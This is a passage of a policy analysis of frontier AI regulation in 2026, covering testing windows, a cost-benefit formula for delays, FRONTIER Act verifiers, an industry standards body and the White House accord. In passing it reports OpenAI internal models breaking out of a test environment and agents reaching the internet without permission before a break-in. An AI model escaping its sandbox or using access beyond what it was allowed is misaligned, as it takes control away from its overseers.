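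Business customers also lose when a developer withdraws a model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* points out that companies build such models into internal tools and autonomous agents, so the effect went well beyond the foreign nationals named in the order. Few customers can have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been available for only three days. Withdrawing a model after six months would disrupt far more work. People who favour acting only after release tend to overlook this disruption. A delay before launch may disappoint customers, but it doesn't break anything they already use.

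A small group of partners had access to GPT-5.6 during the 13 days, so the loss was smaller than if nobody had been able to use it. Some of the delay also came from improvisation rather than testing. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) noted that the government had announced a plan for evaluating new models but hadn't finished it. If the process had been ready, officials could have done at least some of the later tests before the planned launch on 26 June. Industry representatives also seem to have wanted a formal process. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, called for one to replace one-off decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

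### Queues at a small agency

Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the events of June on the government's failure to hire the experts it needed in advance. He called the result an "almost complete moratorium on new releases", PYMNTS reports. That was an exaggeration, since the restrictions covered two companies' newest models and lasted less than three weeks each. CAISI had also completed more than 40 evaluations by then. But his worry about staffing is justified, because even a slightly understaffed agency can cause very long delays.

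Suppose five developers each release a frontier model every 11 weeks, roughly Anthropic's pace in 2026. The agency then receives a new model about every 15 days. If each test takes a team four weeks, two teams can finish one every 14 days, so they can keep up on average but are busy 91 per cent of the time. A few launches close together then create a backlog that takes months to clear. If the models arrive at random times, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 67 days before a test starts.

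With a third team, the average wait falls to about five days. Real launches aren't random, so actual waits could be quite different. Developers could shorten the queue by spreading their launches out, but competitors often launch close together.

A third team of ten testers, at $500,000 a year each, would cost $5 million a year plus computing power. If delaying a frontier model by a day costs society close to that much, the team would quickly pay for itself. Legislatures should therefore tie the agency's budget to the number of models it has to test.

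### Smaller developers

A delay hurts a small developer more than a large one. Anthropic still had its older models to sell in June, and Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. A start-up with one model might have $60 million and spend $20 million a month. Waiting 21 days to release a finished product would use up about $14 million, nearly a quarter of its money, before its first sale. It would also have to spare engineers to answer the testers' questions.

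A compute threshold exempts most small companies from testing, but a capability criterion like the one in Warner's bill could cover a start-up whose small model is very good at hacking. Exempting all small companies would be a mistake, because such a model is just as dangerous when a small company owns it. The agency could instead give priority to developers with no other product to sell and let them submit an earlier checkpoint. They would also get expert testing that they could hardly afford themselves.

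### The lead over China

Critics also fear that delays will help Chinese developers. The risk-analysis firm RANE warned after the GPT-5.6 announcement that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals develop competing models and sell them abroad. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned more broadly that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster, according to Zhou's (2026) summary in *The China Clause*.

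The argument about foreign sales is plausible, since a customer in Brazil who can't get the new American model may try a Chinese one and stay with it. But the size of the effect depends on the length of the delay. A four-day delay would use up only 1 to 2 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months, and a 21-day delay would use up 6 to 12 per cent. If a four-week test came after the 67-day queue, a launch could slip by about 78 days after allowing for the developer's own preparations, or more than a fifth of even a 12-month lead.

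The argument about innovation is weaker, because a rule about release doesn't stop research. While the testers work, the developer can train its next model and its staff can use the finished one. Losing a few days' sales would leave it with less to spend on chips, but those sales are a small part of its budget. Delay could also protect the lead a little, since rivals can train their models on a public model's answers. FutureSearch notes that the news site Semafor linked the action against Fable 5 to suspicions of this kind of copying by Chinese laboratories.

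### Defenders who have to wait

When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, it objected that such a process keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems. Security experts had made the same complaint about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By 15 June, three days after the shutdown, more than 100 of them had demanded the models' return, according to *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026). Defenders can use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. If attackers already have something nearly as good, each day of delay helps them.

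But a general release gives attackers the new model on the same day as defenders. Defenders benefit most if they get it first, so the law should let selected defenders use the model during the testing window. The GPT-5.6 preview partly did this. In the Fable case, even approved organisations had neither model for two weeks. However, the first partners are likely to be large companies and federal agencies, while a rural hospital has to wait for a security supplier to pass on the benefit. The American order tries to reach such places, but a hospital needs staff who can use the tools as well as permission to have them.

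### Delaying training instead

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects including alignment, and customers can still use all its current models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

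Modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later at the median, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is so small because the company's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods, so the run that starts in January may well be better than the one they would have started in November.

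Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right, because Anthropic could lose ground to OpenAI without dangerous AI arriving much later.

During a training delay, unlike a release delay, the model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can steal it, its developer can't misuse it, and it can't break out of a test environment as OpenAI's internal models did. Customers aren't waiting for a finished product, and the developer can use its chips for something else. But regulators have nothing to test. During a release delay, they can learn what the model does, but the developer already has it and can use it to build the next one.

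Internal use of a model affects the speed of AI development more than its launch date does. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build models above a certain level of ability, which differs from controlling when they release them. Lifland estimates that restrictions on internal use would slow AI development much more than the training delay would. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If it continued to do so while AI was rapidly taking over AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. For the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, the estimated delays are about 2 months for AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for office work.

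A release window is therefore a poor way to slow AI development, and for the same reason it does little damage to a country's technical lead. A legislature that wants to slow development needs rules on training and internal use, and the competition argument is much stronger against those rules. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

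### A simple model of costs and benefits

A short formula shows how reversibility and delay combine by comparing a regulator that has only post-market powers with one that also has a testing window. All the values are hypothetical.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model has a serious flaw | 0.02 |
| H | Harm the flaw would cause if nobody acted | $10 billion |
| d | Chance that testers find it before release | 0.5 |
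| a | Share of the harm this averts | 0.9 |
| e | Chance that someone finds it after release, if testers have not | 0.6 |
| b | Share of the harm this averts | 0.5 |
| c | Cost of each day of delay | $5 million |
| W | Days by which the release actually slips | Varies |

W was the length of the window in the release calendar, but here it counts only the days of delay that the window causes.

The expected harm, p·H, is $200 million. With post-market powers alone, the regulator averts a share e·b of it, which is 30 per cent or $60 million. With a window, testers find the flaw half the time and avert 90 per cent of the harm. The other half of the time, the post-market powers still avert 30 per cent on average. Together that makes 60 per cent, or $120 million, so the window adds $60 million. In general, adding a window is worthwhile when:

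p·H·d·(a − e·b) > c·W

If each day of delay costs $5 million, a testing window with a benefit of $60 million justifies delaying a release by up to 12 days. A ten-day delay costs $50 million, which is less than the benefit, but a 21-day delay costs $105 million, which is more. If the developer can prepare for launch during most of a 21-day window and the release slips by only four days, the cost falls to $20 million.

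For an open-weight model, b is zero because a recall prevents no harm. The benefit then rises to $90 million, enough to justify 18 days of delay. A full 21-day delay would still cost slightly more than the benefit, but H might also be higher because users can train away the model's safeguards.

Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

| Change | Benefit of the window | Delay it justifies |
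|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | 12 days |
| Open weights (b = 0) | $90 million | 18 days |
| Flaw ten times rarer (p = 0.002) | $6 million | About 1 day |
| Harm ten times greater (H = $100 billion) | $600 million | 120 days |
| Weak testers (d = 0.1) | $12 million | About 2 days |
| Excellent post-market regulator (e and b = 0.9) | $9 million | About 2 days |

The last two rows matter for legislators on a limited budget. A testing window run by weak testers is hardly worth any delay, and a country whose post-market regulator acts very fast needs a window much less, at least for hosted models.

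The formula can also help choose which version to test. Suppose testing an earlier checkpoint cuts the chance of finding the flaw from 0.5 to 0.35 but causes no delay. The net benefit is $42 million, about the same as the $40 million from testing the final weights with a four-day delay. With a 30-day window, testing the final weights would delay the launch by 13 days and lose $5 million overall, so the earlier checkpoint would be clearly better.

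### What nobody knows

Nobody has a good estimate of p. UK AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, but it can't tell how many of those weaknesses would have led to serious harm. H is no easier to estimate. Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*), so there isn't even a reliable insurance price to go by.

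Very rare disasters can dominate the result. With the other values unchanged, a one-in-10,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm would justify 60 days of delay, but a one-in-100,000 chance would justify only six. No existing test can distinguish between these two chances. Lifland accepts that this makes contested judgements about blocking models unavoidable, but would still rather have government make them than the companies.

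The value of c is uncertain too. Five million dollars is less than 3 per cent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter, but revenue is a poor measure of what society loses. Most customers keep using an older model while they wait, and a sale that moves to a rival is no loss to the country, but users may also value a new model at more than they pay. Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5's output as for its previous top model's, according to FutureSearch, so at least some customers thought the improvement was worth a lot. If c were $50 million, the window in the example would justify barely one day of delay.

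Lawmakers have more control over W than over any of these estimates. They can start the window early, pay for enough testers and let the testers finish ahead of time when a model proves unremarkable. These steps all reduce the delay, so they are sensible whatever the true risk is.

The formula also leaves out several things that count against a window. It treats the searches before and after release as independent, but outside researchers would probably soon have found any flaw that government testers find easily. If e were 0.9 for such flaws, the benefit in the example would fall from $60 million to $45 million. Testers can also raise false alarms, which lengthen the delay needlessly, and someone may steal weights that a developer has handed to the government.

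Other omissions make a testing window look less useful than it is. If testers catch a flaw before launch, the regulator may not have to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses rely on. A warning about a new hacking ability lets defenders prepare even when the developer changes nothing. And if a developer knows that government testers will spend three weeks looking for ways to misuse its model, it has good reason to look for them first.

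## Continuous access and independent verifiers

Testing windows and post-market powers both depend on a model's release date. An alternative is to examine the developer all year round, so that outsiders know its systems before a launch and keep watching them afterwards.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a frontier AI law should apply to the companies doing the most advanced work, regardless of any single model's properties. Their sample text covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current year. They think five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

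They argue in part that training compute has become a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, could outperform many frontier models at programming, but its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Newer models also do better when given more time to work on an answer, which doesn't add to their training compute.

Some risks don't come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop a dangerous project. It might also have a very capable agent that knows no dangerous biology and a much weaker model that does. Testers who examined each separately could pass both and miss what they can do together.

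Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law regulates largely as companies. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug maker's later actions rarely make a drug that has already left the factory more dangerous.

A release date matters much less under this approach. The company could report at regular intervals on new abilities, dangerous tendencies and precautions for every model it is training, storing or selling. It would also report any major decision likely to increase ability or risk substantially, which could include relaxing a safeguard for a new group of customers. The law would not have to define a "new model", avoiding arguments about whether Fable 5.1 was a minor update.

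This works well for hosted models, but for open-weight ones the release date matters as much as ever.

The approach also misses dangerous models from small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, but say the leading developers would still need rules of their own. They are less worried that a large developer could avoid the law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, because banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one.

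### Who needs a verifier under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would also create emergency orders, is the most detailed American attempt at continuous oversight. It would require the biggest developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department to continually assess their safety measures.

In the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the duty applies to a developer that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer and its affiliates must also have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Anthropic earned more than twice the revenue threshold in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

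Requiring both revenue and spending leaves a gap. A laboratory that raised $20 billion from investors, spent it on training and sold nothing would not need a verifier, even though release-based rules also miss companies that use their models only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, whose test depends only on spending, would cover it.

Developers with at least $1 billion in spending and more than $50 million in revenue would need only an annual audit of whether they follow their own published safety framework. The bill requires Commerce to set minimum standards for these frameworks, but an auditor, unlike a verifier, wouldn't have to judge whether the framework is good enough.

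Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Existing developers would have to comply within a year of Commerce licensing the first verifier with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if no organisation qualified.

### What a verifier can see and what it must decide

The bill would require a developer to give its verifier prompt access, on request, to unredacted documents, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. Rep. Trahan's office describes this as access "at any time". The bill doesn't mention weights or checkpoints, but "systems" probably includes them, and the verifier's job expressly covers models that only the company's staff use. The developer could impose narrow security rules, and the verifier would have to report any serious limit on what it could see.

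Access like this might have helped before the Hugging Face break-in. A verifier reading OpenAI's records in late May could have asked why agents were reaching the internet without permission. But OpenAI's own leaders missed similar warning signs in July, so an outsider might have missed them too.

The verifier must decide whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. For example, a model with $30 billion in expected benefits and a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm would meet this standard, because its expected harm is $10 billion.

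That standard is weak because it compares total benefit with total risk. If a $50 million filter would halve the chance of disaster, it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but the developer could leave it out because the model already passes. A better rule would require any safeguard that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Both rules depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate well, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

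The verifier would report at least every six months, sending its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time so that the developer has no formal chance to soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the verifier another seven to judge whether they are adequate. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time.

Developers could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to reply. The bill does not expressly require them to carry out the verifier's recommendations, though Commerce might be able to add that requirement when it writes the rules.

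### A finding one week before release

Suppose a company plans to release a hosted model on 1 July. Its verifier has worked there since January and has accounts, tools and results from earlier checkpoints. On 24 June, the verifier concludes that users can bypass the new filters and get real help making a pathogen, and that the company's mitigation is no longer acceptable.

If the verifier also finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Otherwise it must send a supplemental report within seven days.

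| Date | Imminent catastrophic risk | No imminent catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | Verifier makes its finding | Verifier makes its finding |
| 27 June | Last day to refer it to the Secretary | Nothing due |
| 30 June | Provisional order, if the Secretary allows three days for a fix | Nothing due |
| 1 July | Release blocked if the order covers it | Supplemental report due; release goes ahead |
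| 8 July | Order continues unless lifted | Developer's reply due |
| 15 July | Order continues unless lifted | Verifier's opinion on the reply due |
| 22 July | Order continues unless lifted | Developer's response due at Commerce |

With a referral, the Secretary has just enough time to act. The order can restrict particular uses or groups of users instead of blocking the whole release. But the verifier can't block or restrict a release itself, and the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to answer a referral, so the company can launch on 1 July if the Secretary is still considering it.

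Without a referral, Commerce might receive the supplemental report on launch day and the company's response three weeks later. The company would have to publish redacted versions of regular assessment reports but not supplemental ones, so customers might never hear about the finding.

The verifier's choice therefore matters a great deal, but the bill offers little guidance. Its loose definition of "imminent" would probably cover this model, but a verifier that wants to keep its client has a reason to choose the milder description.

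Lawmakers could fix this by requiring a referral whenever a verifier finds mitigation unacceptable within 30 days of a planned release, and by delaying that release until the Secretary responds or ten days have passed. The delay would be short and predictable, and most launches would go ahead on time.

### A private regulator modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes violations. In July 2026, the Trump administration was considering a similar independent regulator for AI, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that the industry and the administration might soon agree on one, and that its effectiveness would depend on design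 choices they were already making.

That agreement didn't come. After a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning by late September to set up their own body without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a report by The Information. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

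The provisionally named Standards Authority for Frontier AI would write standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

Those powers make FINRA effective. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, so expelling a firm can put it out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, supervises FINRA. An AI company that disliked a ruling by the Standards Authority could leave. Meta may never join, since Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

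Common standards could still be useful. If developers agreed on how to score jailbreaks, a government tester could compare two companies' results, and a legislature could later make the standards compulsory. There is little to adopt at the moment. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared statements by five leading developers and found varied proposals without clear rules.

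### Auditors under the White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 has more definite dates. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it independently, and a committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed. The monitoring should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems in unintended ways.

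The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies have now promised to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is weaker, since the White House said only that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

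An auditor hired on 31 December could therefore wait a month for standards to audit against, and each company may write its own standards. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

The accord covers training, so a serious auditor would have to look at unreleased models. An auditor's report could help a court or an investor. But the accord gives the auditor no right to any particular material, and a company that ignored bad findings would break only a promise that Trump calls morally binding.

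### Independent assessors for the federal scheme

The Federation of American Scientists objects that, under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. This leaves no outside expert able to catch a mistake.

As a remedy, it proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

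NIST would also publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get models early. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, which would make it harder for an administration to favour its allies.

The centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. The Defense Department would pay for a check on the NSA, one of its own agencies. That is still better than no check, and a centre with several federal sponsors could probably risk disagreeing with one of them. But the scheme would remain voluntary, so the assessors would see only what developers chose to submit.

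| Design | Can it see an unreleased model? | Can it stop a release? | Who pays the examiner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Yes, including models for internal use | No, but the Commerce Secretary can | Apparently the developer |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | It would set testing standards; its own access is unclear | No known power | Not announced; FINRA charges its members |
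| White House accord auditors | Probably, if the company cooperates | No | The developer |
| Federation of American Scientists' assessors | Yes, if the developer submits it | No | The federal government |

Only the FRONTIER Act gives outsiders a legal right to see unreleased models and connects what they find to someone who can block a release.

### Can the examiner stay independent?

Critics fear that verifiers will favor the companies that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the top ratings proved badly wrong. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

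The danger may be greater in AI because verifiers have few customers. If eight developers needed verifiers and four organisations held licences, each organisation would have two clients on average, and losing one could cost it half its income. The FRONTIER Act forbids developers to tie an annual auditor's pay to the results, but it has no such rule for verifiers and doesn't stop a developer from replacing a verifier after a critical report.

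The bill's supporters can point to its licensing rules. Commerce must write conflict-of-interest requirements, and a verifier must show that it is independent of the industry. A verifier can also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have unacceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing.

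The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except when wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury, so a careless verifier has little to fear beyond losing its licence. Few organisations would take the work without some protection, but this much protection makes Commerce's supervision very important. Commerce could strengthen the verifiers' independence by assigning them to developers for fixed terms and paying them from a levy on the industry. Developers would still pay but could no longer choose or dismiss their verifiers. Congress would probably have to amend the bill to allow this.

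### Are there enough experts?

Placing a resident team of 12 at each of eight developers would require 96 specialists, about two and a half times the size of the AI Office's safety team in July 2026. Many of these specialists would probably come from CAISI, UK AISI and the few independent testing organisations, which are already short of people.

Private verifiers can at least pay more than a government, and the FRONTIER Act lets them subcontract specialised work, so one biology laboratory could serve several of them. Resident teams also save time. The earlier schedule for a thorough test set aside the first five of its 30 working days for getting access and adapting tests, and a verifier could do most of that work long before a launch. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that focusing on a few large companies avoids spreading officials' scarce attention over many minor models.

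These replies suggest the workload could become manageable for a few companies, but not soon. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers exist and whether they can meet demand. It would be sensible to start with two or three developers and expand as verifiers hire and train staff.

### Does the state need verifiers as well as testers?

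CAISI and the NSA already test models, so some people will see verifiers as a wasteful addition that makes developers answer the same questions twice. A more serious worry is that officials who rely on private verifiers' reports will lose the ability to judge them.

Independent verifiers and government testers would duplicate some work, but they mostly do different things. A verifier can spend months learning who has access to a model, how staff monitor it and whether they fix the problems they find. Government testers bring classified knowledge that a private verifier may lack. The two could share results to avoid repeating routine tests, and government testers could rerun a sample to check the verifier's work.

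The worry about lost expertise is harder to answer. Commerce would have to judge a verifier's methods before granting a licence, and in the example above the Secretary could have only four days between a referral and the launch. A department without its own testers would have to trust either the verifier or the developer, and the developer's engineers would know far more about the model. Verifiers can therefore reduce the government's own testing, but Commerce would still need a team that could reproduce a worrying result within a couple of days.
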